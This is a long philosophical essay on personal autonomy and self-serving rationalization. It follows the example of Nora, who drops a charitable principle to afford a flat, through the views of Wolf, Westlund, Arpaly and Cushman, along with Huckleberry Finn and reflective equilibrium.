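We can test the view by imagining that both Noras change over ten years. The self-serving Nora has moved to another city and no longer cares about the flat. She comes across the old argument and works through her original objections without caring how it turns out. She finds good answers and keeps her principle because of them. It would be harsh to say that the principle can never be her own because of one bad month. The honest Nora has grown so comfortable that she refuses to hear any objection to her principle. The way she acquired it does little to make it her own now. In both cases, her present state seems to matter more than her distant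 past.

But the critic has only addressed whether Nora now governs herself by her principle. Her history is evidence about that, and later facts can outweigh it. A separate question is whether she governed herself when she gave up her old principle, cancelled her donations and signed the lease, and nothing she does afterwards can change the answer. Someone who signs a contract while drunk may read it the next morning and decide to stand by it. She is then bound by her own decision, but she was still drunk when she signed. Likewise, after her honest review ten years later, the self-serving Nora could say that the principle had become her own and still admit that she had adopted it because she wanted the flat.

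## Whether the agent answers to reasons and to other people

If the self-serving Nora makes her principle her own after ten years, she does so by returning to her old objections and letting the answers determine whether she keeps it. Some philosophers think a person governs herself by a commitment only if she can respond in this way to the reasons for and against it, so that she would change it if the reasons changed.

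The idea applies to the month in which Nora changed her mind. The honest Nora would have gone on giving if she had found a serious flaw in her colleague's argument. The self-serving Nora would have accepted a somewhat worse argument, and she would have rejected this one if somebody else had already taken the flat.

### Being able to respond to reasons

The American philosopher Susan Wolf defends an influential version of this view in *Freedom Within Reason* (1990). She holds that people are morally responsible for what they do only if they can recognize what is true and good and act accordingly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Wolf and others with similar theories also suggest that someone who lacks this ability does not really govern herself.

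In an earlier essay, Wolf imagined JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up at his father's side and comes to share his values. As an adult, JoJo has people imprisoned or tortured on a whim. He fully approves of the desires he acts on, so he passes Frankfurt's test of endorsement. But Wolf doubts that he is responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to see what is wrong with his values.

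Unlike JoJo, Nora can tell good reasons from convenient ones. She would notice at once if her landlord talked himself out of returning a deposit, but she failed to notice when she talked herself out of her principle. Wolf can therefore hold her responsible for doing so, which seems right. But both Noras have the ability that Wolf requires, so it doesn't distinguish them. Mele raises a different problem with treating this ability as enough for autonomy. Suppose that a man deliberately makes himself insensitive to the good, and brainwashers then restore his sensitivity. He can now respond to reasons, but his new values are hardly his own.

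Bernard Berofsky's idea of inner barriers to objectivity is closer to what goes wrong with the self-serving Nora. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berofsky finds broad support in psychology and psychiatry for the view that certain inner states undermine autonomy by "persisting in a way that removes them from experiential review" and from the influence of new information. Someone with a phobia of dogs, for example, may stay just as frightened however many gentle dogs she meets, though she learns from experience in other areas. Nora's new principle may be equally isolated. If her colleague withdrew his argument, she might decide that she had never relied on it. But a person with a phobia usually knows that her fear is unreasonable, while Nora thinks she reached her principle by reasoning.

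Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, makes the capacity to respond to genuine reasons and values central to autonomy. He opposes what he calls formal theories, such as Frankfurt's and Christman's. These theories don't limit what an autonomous person may choose or require her to be able to recognize what is really valuable. A formal theory may require her to treat some considerations as reasons, but they need not be good reasons.

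Knutzen argues mainly from responsibility. We admire people, or think less of them, for how they run their lives, and we object more strongly to overruling an adult for her own good than to overruling a child. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. Stopping him is easier to justify than stopping someone who knows the risk, and Knutzen suggests that this is because the first man is less responsible for his choice. He argues that if autonomy brings responsibility, it requires more than a well-ordered set of attitudes. He also accuses formal theorists of drawing an arbitrary line between facts and values. If a man has less control over his choice because he can't see that a bridge is rotten, it is hard to explain why being unable to see what is worth living for should make no difference.

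Like Wolf, Knutzen requires only a capacity, which a person may have but not use. To distinguish the two Noras, we have to ask whether reasons actually changed each one's mind.

### Being ruled by the right values

If good reasons matter so much, why should people also want to rule themselves? Philip Pettit and Michael Smith recommend replacing autonomy with orthonomy, or right rule. They point out that a person's higher-order desires may be hang-ups or the result of conditioning. In that case, bringing her other desires into line with them is no better than any other way of ending an inner conflict.

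O'Shea, in *Autonomy and Orthonomy*, distinguishes a narrow version of their ideal from a broad one. In the narrow version, a person's desires follow her deliberation, so she wants things as strongly as she values them. In the broad version, her deliberation must also respond to good reasons. The self-serving Nora meets the narrow standard by the time she moves in, because she now values the flat about as much as she wants it. She fails the broad standard, and would fail it even if her new principle were sound, because O'Shea holds that people must act on good reasons and not merely in agreement with them.

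Christman objects to building such a standard into autonomy because nobody would meet it all the time, it would reduce autonomy to clear thinking, and it would lose the connection between autonomy and self-government. O'Shea answers that an ideal may be demanding and that people may meet it to different degrees. The standard also requires more than clear thinking, since reasons have to shape a person's feelings and desires as well as her opinions.

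He takes the third objection most seriously. He replies that the ability to recognize reasons belongs to a person as much as her desires do, and that recognizing a reason is not obeying someone else's will. Christman himself excludes manifest inconsistency, and so already holds people to a standard they might reject. This seems a good reply for the honest Nora. When she accepts her colleague's argument because she sees that it is good, the colleague has not taken control of her.

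However, O'Shea also thinks that reason can be tyrannical. He borrows a comparison from Friedrich Schiller, in which a person ruled by impulse is like a state under mob rule, and a person whose reason merely suppresses her impulses is like a monarchy. If Nora had kept giving but resented every payment and longed for the flat, O'Shea would say that she governed herself only to a limited extent. He wants people to form habits and feelings that make it easier to do as they should, without compromising on what reason requires.

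This may be too demanding if Mele is right that conflict between desires does not make people unfree. And if Nora came to see inner harmony as a mark of freedom, she would have another motive to adjust her principle.

### Three questions about Nora

To find out whether reasons changed Nora's mind, we could first ask whether she would have accepted the new principle if it had meant giving up the flat. Of the two Noras, only the honest one would still have accepted it if it had required her to spend the money on a sick brother.

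Someone could give the wrong answer to this question without having rationalized. An honest person might accept a good argument when she has nothing to lose, even though she would have resisted it if it had threatened something she loved. She would then be biased only in the imagined case. It is fairer to ask whether she would have accepted the argument if she had never seen the flat. We already know the answer for the self-serving Nora, because she had heard the argument years earlier and rejected it.

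Someone could also give the right answer for a bad reason. Sticker (2022), in *Who Is Rationalising?*, mentions Kant's "fantastically virtuous" person, who finds duties everywhere, and adds that people can become attached to thinking of themselves as moral saints. Such a person might accept a principle because it meant losing the flat. Besides, what people owe sometimes depends on how much they would lose. If a principle would leave Nora homeless, she could reasonably doubt it for that reason.

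We could also ask whether she would accept the same argument from someone whose conduct she dislikes. Suppose Nora has a rich uncle who has never given anything to anyone outside the family, and she has always thought him stingy. If he defended himself with her colleague's argument, it would be just as good as when her colleague made it. If she found it convincing from her colleague but a feeble excuse from her uncle, something besides the argument must have influenced her.

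But this question is better for detecting a bias about people than one about conclusions. The self-serving Nora wants the conclusion to be true, so she might welcome it from anyone, and might decide that she had misjudged her uncle. We learn more from what she thinks of him once she has moved in. If she still calls him mean for giving nothing to strangers, she is judging him by a standard she has dropped for herself.

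The third question is whether Nora follows the principle when it is inconvenient, which her friends can learn by waiting. Her colleague argued that duties grow out of shared life and mutual dependence. On that principle Nora owes nothing to strangers, but she may owe a great deal to the aunt who helped bring her up. If the aunt needs expensive care three years later, an honest Nora would pay for it, or at least admit that she should, while a self-serving Nora might decide that an aunt is hardly a relation, as Fanny Dashwood did about her husband's half-sisters.

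Again, the result could mislead us. The honest Nora might fail to pay because she is weak-willed, even though she adopted the principle honestly. The self-serving Nora might pay because she is fond of her aunt, or because after three years she has come to hold the principle sincerely. And if she had no relatives, she could hold it all her life without ever having to pay.

Sticker thinks that we can never tell from a single judgement that someone is rationalizing, so we should look for patterns. In one example, a man votes against a tax on libertarian grounds, takes a lenient Kantian view of his duties to the poor, and defends sweatshops because of their good consequences. Each position may be defensible, but the man always picks the principle that suits him. Sticker also looks for distinctions that have no rationale beyond excusing the case at hand, and for purely verbal tricks, as when a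 vegetarian friend of his who ate a lot of fish called them "wiggling plants of the sea".

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose nine in ten of a self-serving person's changes of principle suit her, compared with half of an honest person's. Each convenient change then multiplies the odds that she is self-serving by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If we start at even odds, one such change raises the probability to only about 64 per cent, the same as the timing of Nora's change did. Five in a row raise it to about 95 per cent. This works only if the changes are independent, so if Nora cancels five donations because of one argument, they count as one change.

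A clever rationalizer could prepare for all these questions by choosing a principle with a respectable rationale, dropping her criticism of her uncle and paying for her aunt's care. Sticker admits that rationalizations can meet his standards, and thinks the ones that do are the most potent. But if Nora has to follow her principle everywhere to enjoy the flat, she gains less by adopting it, though she may still think the flat is worth it.

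### When people disagree about the reasons

Wolf, Knutzen and the defenders of orthonomy all rely on a distinction between good and bad reasons, but people disagree about which reasons are good. Kant believed that everyone grasps the moral law, so he explained other moral views as the product of rationalizing. Sticker points out that Kant's opponents could explain his view the same way.

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can ask for much greater sacrifices than Kant did. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that comfortable people should give up most of their unnecessary spending to help those who are very badly off, for as long as there are such people. Kant allows more latitude in helping others, and he thinks we also have duties to ourselves. A consequentialist might suspect that these doctrines are rationalizations for keeping one's money.

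Sticker concludes that neither side can use this charge to refute the other while they still disagree about which theory is correct, because the charge assumes an answer to that question. Nor can we settle the matter by assuming that the more demanding theory is the honest one, since a demanding principle can still be false.

Nora's friends could get into the same difficulty. One who agrees with Singer might say nobody could sincerely think strangers have no claim on her. Another who agrees with her colleague might say her donations were always a way of feeling generous while she neglected her brother. Each treats a principle he rejects as evidence that she is dishonest.

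The three questions about Nora mostly avoid this problem because they test for inconsistency rather than error. Both friends can agree that her opinion of an argument about charity should not depend on whether she has seen a nice flat. They can also agree that she should judge her uncle by the same standard as herself, and that if she believes in duties to her family, she should carry them out.

Still, the questions are not completely neutral. An egoist, who thinks people should always do what benefits them, might say the flat was an excellent reason for Nora to change her principle. To compare her with her uncle, we must also decide whether it matters that he is much richer. This problem is worse for some of Sticker's signs, because people who disagree about morality will often disagree about whether a distinction is arbitrary. He acknowledges that his standards make assumptions about good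 reasoning, but they do not assume any particular moral theory.

Avoiding the problem has a drawback, because someone with a perfectly consistent bias shows no inconsistency. If Nora had always cared only about her family and had chosen every principle to match, she could answer all three questions well.

### Answering other people's criticism

Other people often notice inconsistencies that a person misses in herself. The self-serving Nora no longer thinks of her old objections, but a friend could remind her of them.

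For Andrea Westlund, autonomy includes a disposition to hold oneself answerable to outside criticism of the commitments that guide one's reasoning (Lee, 2022, *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*). A person without this disposition is merely in the grip of her commitments.

Westlund contrasts two women who always defer to their husbands. When a friend asks the first why she has agreed to a disruptive move for her husband's job, she struggles to answer, then says she just wants him to have what he wants. The second is an anti-feminist who believes wives should defer and is ready to defend that belief. Westlund counts only the second as autonomous, because others can argue with her and she takes their questions as addressed to her. Lee wonders whether the two are so different if the anti-feminist's only reason is that the Bible tells her to defer. Lee also worries that a person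 who explains herself well may be hiding the influence of an oppressive upbringing.

The same worry applies to skilled rationalizers. In the commentaries on Westlund by Benson, Christman and colleagues (2011), James Rocha gives the example of Clayton Bigsby, a Dave Chappelle sketch character who is a blind white supremacist and does not know that he is black. Bigsby has written many books defending his views, and Rocha thinks Westlund would have to call him autonomous even if he kept those views after learning that he is black.

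Westlund (2011) disagrees in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, saying that answerability takes more than skill in argument. A person must also feel that she owes others an answer and accept that she might be unable to defend some of her commitments. Bigsby is in the grip of his values because he is too confident in his arguments to consider that he might be wrong.

This is a good reply, and it applies to the self-serving Nora. Suppose her friend says, "You used to think that argument was weak." If Nora admits that she did and wonders what changed her mind, she is answerable even if she has no defence ready. If she would have a fluent reply to any objection, she resembles Bigsby. Her friend may find it hard to tell which is true of her, because anyone can say "I might be wrong, of course" without meaning it, and someone who has honestly thought a question through may also have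 a reply to every objection.

In the same commentaries, Christman asks why the critics need to be people. If the point is to make sure someone has thought through her values, a cleverly programmed machine could ask the questions, and Westlund even allows imaginary critics. Westlund answers that feeling one owes a response is a relation to others and to oneself, and that skill at handling questions can't replace it. Nora also has a more practical reason to talk to real people. If she imagined her critics, she would probably imagine ones she could answer, whereas her friend remembers what she used to say and has no stake in the flat. Even with real people, she could avoid being challenged by talking only to friends who had just bought larger homes themselves.

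Another objection is that a person may govern herself well but dislike explaining herself. Lee discusses Betty, a patient described by the clinical ethicist Ingra Schellenberg. Betty had long preferred to live alone. She refused skin-graft surgery that might have saved her life, and seemed to think it unreasonable for her doctors to demand reasons. Westlund judges that Betty was in the grip of the value she placed on independence and on opposing authority, and so did not govern herself in this decision.

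Westlund limits what critics may demand. Their relationship with the person must make sense of their concern, and they must accept different kinds of response. Someone who feels threatened by a more articulate critic may think about the criticism in private or answer it by changing how she behaves. Lee still thinks this asks too much of some people, and Schellenberg notes that socially vulnerable people may be especially likely to find such conversations threatening.

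These limits make Westlund's proposal more plausible but her verdict on Betty less so. We can infer little from Betty's silence in front of her doctors about what she would have said to someone she trusted, or what she thought about when alone. Suppose a quiet Nora shrugs when her friend questions her about the flat, then goes home, thinks about the criticism for a week and starts giving again. She has responded to it far better than a Nora who argues brilliantly all evening and never thinks about it again.

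Nora's friends should therefore ask her why she changed her mind, as Lee recommends, before deciding that the change was not her own. They may learn of reasons they had not considered. But her answers can't settle whether the change was her own, and the chapter *Answerability* argues that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy.

### Governing oneself by bad reasons

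The main objection to making autonomy depend on good reasons is that people can govern themselves by bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that self-government is possible for someone who cannot tell right from wrong. A man who spends twenty years ruining a rival might resist distractions, learn from his mistakes and give up pleasures that would get in his way. His reasons are terrible, but he seems to have more control over his life than most people.

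Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, describes the two sides of this dispute. On one view, any values are compatible with autonomy as long as the person accepts them on her own. On the other, she must be able to modify her values in the light of objective ones. Wolf and Knutzen require only the ability to do this, so they can partly accommodate the vengeful man, who may be autonomous in pursuing revenge if he could have seen that it was worthless. But they can't say this about JoJo, who also makes plans and carries them out.

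We can distinguish the two Noras with a weaker requirement, that people respond to what they themselves count as reasons, by the standards they apply elsewhere. The honest Nora meets this requirement even if her colleague's argument is bad and she really does owe strangers a tenth of her income. The vengeful man may meet it too. The self-serving Nora does not, because she wouldn't accept that wanting a flat is a good reason for anyone to believe something about charity.

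O'Shea would probably find this too weak. He argues that if a person's own opinions determine what counts as correct, orthonomy becomes little more than inner harmony, which people can achieve by changing their standards. Nora might decide that everyone, including her uncle and her landlord, should believe whatever lets them sleep at night. She would then be consistent, and would meet the weaker requirement. To criticize her, we would have to say that she was wrong about how people should form their beliefs. That claim also goes beyond her own standards, but Kant and Singer could both accept it without first agreeing on what she owes to strangers.

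## When the impulse is right and the principle is wrong

Nora's old principle was decent, so it is easy to side with it against her wish for a larger flat. But nobody should defend the principle held by Huckleberry Finn, the narrator of Mark Twain's 1884 novel. He believes that helping a slave to escape is stealing from the slave's owner, and that God punishes people for it. If his feelings had led him to give up this belief, we would hardly call the change corrupt.

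### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has run away from his owner, Miss Watson. As they near the town where Jim expects to reach freedom, Huck begins to feel guilty. He thinks that Miss Watson never did him any harm and that he is helping to steal her property. He sets out in a canoe to report Jim, but meets two armed men hunting for runaways. When they ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck says white, and lets them think there is smallpox on board so that they keep away. Afterwards he is ashamed of being too weak to do right. Later in the novel, he writes a letter telling Miss Watson where Jim is, remembers how kind Jim has been to him, and tears it up, expecting to go to hell.

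Huck is weak-willed in the standard sense, but his weakness leads him to do the right thing. Philosophers call this inverse akrasia ("akrasia" is Greek for lack of self-control). Jonathan Bennett, who made the case famous among philosophers in 1974, described it as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. He compared Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who acknowledged that mass murder distressed the men who carried it out and praised them for enduring it. It would have been far better if they had given in to their distress.

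The test of endorsement gives odd results here. Huck fails it because he disapproves of the desire that moves him, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does, while the self-serving Nora passes. Some theories hold people responsible only for what comes from a "real self", made up of their reflective judgments or higher-order volitions. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, object that such theories cannot explain why we praise Huck. They propose that praise and blame depend on how well the beliefs and desires behind an action are integrated into the whole personality. Well-integrated beliefs and desires are deep and conflict little with other deep ones. Huck's care for Jim may well be deeper than his opinions about property, which he picked up from the adults around him.

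*Unprincipled virtue* (Arpaly, 2003) argues that people can respond to moral reasons without recognizing them as such. Harman (2007) explains in *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue* that Arpaly's central claim is that a person deserves praise for responding to whatever features in fact make an action right. On Arpaly's reading, Huck's time on the raft has shown him that Jim is a person much like himself. This moves him to protect Jim, though he would deny that it gives him a good reason to. If he had lied to the armed men only because they frightened him, he would have told the same lie but deserved no praise.

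Arpaly thinks it can even be rational to act against one's best judgment. Metapsychology's review of her book *Unprincipled Virtue* adds that this seems to hold when the judgment rests on ignorance, bias or some other error. This is plausible because a person's best judgment is only his attempt to work out what his reasons support, and it may leave out something important that he has noticed.

Still, we can praise Huck without saying he governs himself. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* argues that philosophers who base responsibility on the quality of a person's will should stop talking about real selves. We could then admire the concern that Huck's lie showed without deciding whether his concern or his conscience represents him. And he does lack self-government in one respect. He thinks protecting Jim is wrong, so another time he might find the self-control to turn Jim in.

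Huck's concern for Jim is not perfectly reliable either. In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Clarke (2020) asks what philosophers should make of the last part of the novel, known as the evasion. By then Jim is a prisoner on a farm, and Huck goes along when his friend Tom Sawyer turns the rescue into a long and dangerous game. We would expect a boy who fully appreciated Jim's humanity to resist more.

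Huck never revises his principle, but suppose he had come to believe that nobody can own another person, and had questioned slavery only because he had grown fond of Jim. The change would look self-serving, since the new principle permits what he already wants. But discovering that Jim is a person like himself would both make him want to help and give him a reason to reject the old principle. An impulse can therefore lead to a genuine revision if it makes someone notice a reason that bears on whether the principle is sound.

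Huck might also have revised his principle only because he wanted company on the raft. We could tell the difference if Jim decided to travel on alone. If Huck had understood that nobody may own Jim, he would let him go, however sadly. If he only wanted to keep his friend, he would look for reasons why Jim ought to stay.

Nora might have learned something from her wish for the flat too. Perhaps she had been more miserable in her cramped rooms than she liked to admit, which would be relevant to whether a tenth of her income is too much to ask. But she came to deny that strangers have any claim on her, and her misery is irrelevant to that.

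### Cushman on learning from one's own behaviour

Some people may do better by trusting their impulses and finding reasons afterwards than by following an argument wherever it leads. Ellis (2016), in a blog post written with Schwitzgebel, mentions this as one reason rationalization may not be so bad, since our intuitive judgments about ethics may be more trustworthy than our reasoning.

In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) develops a general theory of this kind. He uses "rationalization" for a process in which someone acts, makes up the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and then adopts them. This does not require a biased search. But it seems foolish, because it can turn one mistake into two. If you want a biscuit, know that the biscuits are in the kitchen, and absent-mindedly walk into the living room, you should not conclude that the biscuits are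 in the living room. Cushman explains in five steps why evolution would have given people such a habit.

1. Reasoning is only one influence on what people do. Instinct, habit and social norms also move them, often without any thought about consequences.
2. Natural selection, experience of reward and cultural evolution have shaped these other influences, so they tend to make people do useful things.
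3. A person's behaviour therefore often reflects facts about the world that she has never put into the form of a belief.
4. If she asks which beliefs and desires would have made her behaviour sensible, she can recover some of those facts.
5. If she then adopts those beliefs and desires, she can use them when she reasons about other matters.

Suppose a woman who knows nothing about snakes instinctively recoils from one, then explains her reaction by deciding that snakes are dangerous. That belief can't be why she recoiled, since she didn't hold it at the time, but it is true of many snakes, and she can now warn her children about them. Cushman calls such an explanation a "useful fiction".

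Norms can work in the same way. Women in Fiji avoid certain seafood, most of it toxic, while they are pregnant or nursing. A mother who had simply obeyed the taboo might conclude that the food is dangerous and also keep it from sick relatives, whom the taboo does not cover. But Fijian mothers may not reason this way. In a commentary on Cushman's article, Dahl and Waltzer point out that most of the mothers in the original study already believed the food was risky.

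Cushman's example of a habit is a tennis player who always rushes to the net after serving. When asked why, she says she wanted to win the point quickly while her opponent was off balance. She may never have had this aim before, but now she can pursue it deliberately and perhaps find other ways to achieve it.

He compares all this to a problem in computer science called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program has a goal and learns which actions achieve it. In the inverse problem, the program observes someone's actions and infers the goal. People do this whenever they see a man running after a bus and conclude that he wants to catch it. According to Cushman, they treat their own behaviour in much the same way. The inference follows Bayes' rule:

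P(beliefs, desires | action) ∝ P(action | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The left side is the probability that someone has certain beliefs and desires, given what she did. It is proportional to how likely those beliefs and desires would have made the action, multiplied by how plausible they were to begin with. The second factor rules out far-fetched explanations. If snakes fired crossbows, that would be an excellent reason to recoil from them, but it is very unlikely that they do.

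Suppose the woman had thought there was a 30 per cent chance that snakes are dangerous. She assumes that she would recoil nine times in ten if they were, and one time in ten if they were not. After recoiling, she should raise her estimate to about 79 per cent. This moves her towards the truth, since people acquired the instinct because snakes are dangerous.

The same reasoning could badly mislead Nora. Suppose she had signed the lease first, when she thought there was only a 30 per cent chance that she owed nothing to strangers, and then treated her signing as evidence about what she owed. If she assumes she acted reasonably, she might estimate that she would sign 80 per cent of the time if she owed nothing, but only 5 per cent of the time if she owed a tenth of her income. She should then be about 87 per cent sure that she owes nothing. But Nora badly wanted the flat. If she would have signed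 70 per cent of the time even if she owed the money, her signing should raise her estimate only from 30 to about 33 per cent. She can learn much about her duties from her behaviour only if her duties had some influence on it.

Huck's case raises a different problem for Cushman, because two of the influences on Huck conflict. His society's norms require him to return Jim, but his affection for Jim makes him unwilling to. If he learned from the norms, he would conclude that Jim is property. Cushman's original list of influences left out emotions. Peter Railton, another commentator, argues that they belong on it because a feeling can sum up a lot of information that a person hasn't yet sorted out. That seems right about Huck's affection, but his guilt is also a feeling, and he needs a way to decide which of the two to learn from.

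### What happens to the map

D'Cruz (2020), in *Rationalization and self-sabotage*, replies that rationalization often damages people's ability to plan. He borrows Frank Ramsey's description of belief as a map by which we steer. Rationalization puts false information on that map. A scientist whose colleagues think her research is unsound may prefer to believe that her ideas are too original for them to understand. A man who hides his growing credit card debts from his wife may tell himself that the truth would make her unbearably anxious. If they come to believe these stories, the scientist may stick to her project until she loses her career, and the husband may keep lying until he loses his marriage. They would then fail by their own standards because they acted on false beliefs.

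D'Cruz suggests distinguishing rationalization that draws information from instinct, habit and norms from rationalization that begins with wishful thinking. If the same mental process produces both, someone who trained herself never to make excuses might also learn less from her instincts.

He and several other commentators add that people often rationalize before they act, and sometimes could not act without doing so. Dana has to persuade herself that she may keep the $20 before she walks away with it, and Nora changes her mind before she signs the lease. Cushman accepts this correction. It matters for Nora because she had not yet done anything she could learn from, so she could learn only from her wish.

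Other critics doubt that rationalization generally leads people to the truth. Jake Quilty-Dunn thinks its purpose is to protect people's belief that they are good, competent and stable, so that they stay motivated and avoid depression. He cites a study in which people who had just eaten beef jerky were less likely to believe that cows have emotions than people who had just eaten cashews. Eating beef provides no evidence about the minds of cows, so rationalizing may have made the beef eaters more comfortable, but it could hardly have made their beliefs about cows more accurate.

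Stephen and Jonathan Weinberg argue that we should trust the process only where people get frequent feedback. Someone who takes a bad route to work will soon find out, but someone who saves too little for retirement may not find out for thirty years. They say choosing an education or a spouse is similar, because people do it rarely and the stakes are high. Nora's case is even worse, because if she is wrong about what she owes to strangers, other people bear the consequences and she may never find out.

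Stanford and colleagues notice that a person who treats her behaviour as evidence may count the same influence repeatedly. In their example, some instinct makes a man walk his dog along the road instead of the river, and he explains this by deciding that he is a little afraid of the river path. The next day the same instinct makes him avoid the path again, and he decides he must be more afraid than he thought. In the end he is terrified, though he has learned nothing new. Nora could become surer of her principle in the same way each time she threw away a letter from a charity.

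Groups can also rationalize what they do. Jesse Graham gives the example of manifest destiny, the doctrine that white Americans had a mission to settle the continent, which people have used to justify slavery and the killing of Native Americans. A shared belief like this can hold a group together even if it is false. Huck's principle that Jim was Miss Watson's property also suited the people who taught it to him, and it probably survived partly for that reason. If so, his affection for Jim was working against a rationalization that other people had made long before he was born.

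In his response to the commentaries, Cushman distinguishes self-serving rationalization, which makes a person's behaviour look good, from what he calls self-benefitting rationalization, which improves her later reasoning. He thinks both exist and leaves open whether they share a mechanism. He also replies to critics who think the measured effects of rationalization are too small to matter. Experimenters usually trick people into arbitrary choices, he argues, so we should expect people to learn little from them. Someone in a travel agency who feels strongly drawn to Greece has more to learn by trying to work out why.

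That is a fair defence of his theory, but it also means that the familiar experiments do not show the useful kind of rationalization. Cushman's best evidence for it may be research that the psychologist Wim De Neys describes in his commentary. Some people give the right answer to a tricky arithmetic problem at once, but can give a good explanation of why it is right only after thinking about it.

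Even if Cushman is right, he has shown only that rationalization is useful on average. Suppose it improves seven of every ten beliefs it affects. It would be worth having, but we would still have to examine Nora's belief to find out whether it was one of the seven.

Cushman also measures usefulness by biological fitness, roughly a person's success in leaving descendants. A woman who spends her money on more room for her family, rather than on strangers in another country, may well do better by this measure, regardless of what she owes those strangers. Cushman acknowledges that philosophers may want a different kind of improvement. His theory also doesn't address autonomy, since a person could adopt a useful desire without controlling the process that produced it.

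### Reflective equilibrium and convenient changes

Cushman sees reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls made central to moral philosophy, as another example of the same learning. A person begins with general principles and judgments about particular cases. When they conflict, she changes either or both as little as she can to make them agree. For example, someone who thinks that lying is always wrong may also judge that Huck was right to lie to the armed men. Most people would keep the judgment and add an exception to the principle. But someone who believes in fair pay and sees nothing wrong with underpaying her cleaner should probably keep the principle and give the cleaner a rise.

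Cushman takes case judgments seriously because instinct, experience and culture have shaped them, so they may contain something that a person's principles leave out. On this view, Huck could have reasoned his way out of his belief in slavery by asking which principle would make sense of his judgment that he must not betray Jim. But the same reasoning also seems to allow Nora to change the principle that forbids her to take the flat, because she judges that she may take it.

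Agreement between Nora's new principle and her judgment is not enough to justify the change. Simon and Holyoak compare reflective equilibrium to a process they have studied in people facing difficult decisions. As one option begins to look better, considerations in its favour come to seem stronger and those against it weaker, until a hard choice looks obvious. This happens before people decide, and mostly without their noticing. Nora's new principle may seem obviously right only because she has gone through this process.

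Cushman similarly argues that a person whose principle and judgment conflict should keep the more trustworthy of the two, rather than make them coherent in just any way. For comparison, a company with offices in New York and Los Angeles could get a single headquarters by moving everyone to Topeka, but it would do better to find out which office performs well and move the other one there. Cushman leaves it to future research to explain how people could tell whether the principle or the judgment is more trustworthy.

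Convenient changes to a principle are harder to make because a principle covers many cases. If Nora owes nothing to anyone outside her family, she is permitted to walk past a stranger's child who is drowning in a shallow pond. If she still thinks that she must pull the child out, she has to abandon the new principle or find a relevant difference between the child and the people she used to help. She might say that emergencies are special, but then she has to explain why a famine is not an emergency. Each adjustment makes the change harder to defend, though someone who wanted the flat enough could go on adjusting until the principle fitted all her judgments.

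Rawls adds a second restraint by starting only from considered judgments, which exclude those people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain one way or the other. This rules out Nora's judgment about her own lease. But it also rules out Jim's judgment that nobody may own him, because he has more to gain from it than anyone, and Huck's judgment, because he was upset and frightened. A method that excludes the judgments of the people slavery hurt most is a poor way to find out what was wrong with slavery.

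So when a person has a stake in a judgment, it seems better to check the judgment than to reject it for that reason. We can ask whether people with no stake, or with something to lose, come to agree once they know the facts. Many people who gained nothing from the abolition of slavery came to agree with Jim. Some people with no stake might also agree with Nora's colleague.

The philosopher Norman Daniels has defended a wider version of the method, in which a person also considers rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant facts. For Nora, these would include her old objections and the fact that they stopped troubling her when she saw the flat. If she considered all of this and still preferred the new principle, her change of mind would be much more respectable. But she could follow the method and still give an unwelcome objection less weight than it deserves.

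### Whether an excuse can become a commitment

Even a bad excuse may lead to improvement if the person has to live by it. In *Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc*, Summers (2016) counts an explanation of one's own behaviour as a rationalization if it is sincere but much worse than some other explanation. A rationalization can still be true. A guest who leaves a party early may say truthfully that he is going to see a friend, but we understand his leaving better if we know that the friend is his drug dealer and he is an addict.

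Summers describes two benefits of such explanations. First, a person who explains an action also offers a justification for it, and a justification applies to more than one action. If she says that she bought a book because she likes to write in the margins, she implies that this is a good reason for buying books, and she can then discover whether she accepts that reason. In the published paper (2017), Summers stresses the practical pressure to be consistent, which forces people to work out which reasons they are prepared to act on.

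The second benefit is that explanations can make ordinary actions meaningful, and sometimes become true. Summers imagines that he stopped eating meat because his best friend had, but told people he had ethical concerns. As he repeated these concerns, he might come to find them convincing and avoid meat because of them. He does not claim that such benefits outweigh the drawbacks of rationalization.

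Other people add to the pressure. Altay and Mercier think rationalizations mainly serve to protect people's reputations, and work only because they commit the speaker. When someone justifies herself, she tells her listeners which values they can expect her to act on, and she loses their trust if she doesn't act on them. Suppose Nora tells everyone at dinner that family comes first, and then her brother asks for help with his rent. She may pay at first only because she would be embarrassed to refuse.

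A person may also need to think that she acts for reasons at all. People confabulate when they sincerely give ill-grounded explanations. *Stranger than Fiction* argues that everyday confabulation can support people's sense of themselves as competent and largely coherent agents. It adds that people can correct the ignorance behind these explanations by learning what really influenced them.

The American philosopher John Doris goes further in *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), arguing that people can exercise agency without accurately knowing why they act. He uses "defeater" for a cause of someone's behaviour that she would not accept as a reason for it if she knew about it. Because defeaters may be so common, Doris, like Christman, thinks accurate reflection is too much to require. In his view, people exercise agency when their conduct expresses their values, which they develop and keep to largely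 by explaining themselves to one another. These explanations can help even when they are wrong. A man who took up swimming to get out of the house may tell his friends that he does it for his health, and keep going because they ask him about it. If he comes to value his health, his swimming then expresses that value.

By Doris's definition, the flat is a defeater for Nora's change of mind, but this need not undermine everything she does afterwards. She might go on paying her brother's rent, first from embarrassment and then because she sees how much he had been struggling and how little she had noticed. After a few years, she might be willing to give up the flat if he needed the money. She would then be acting on a principle she had adopted as an excuse, even when it led her to choices she would not have made when she adopted it.

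The vegetarian's excuse committed him to giving something up, so living by it tested whether he meant it. Her case is harder in this respect, because her excuse let her keep something, and she might never have faced such a test without her brother's troubles.

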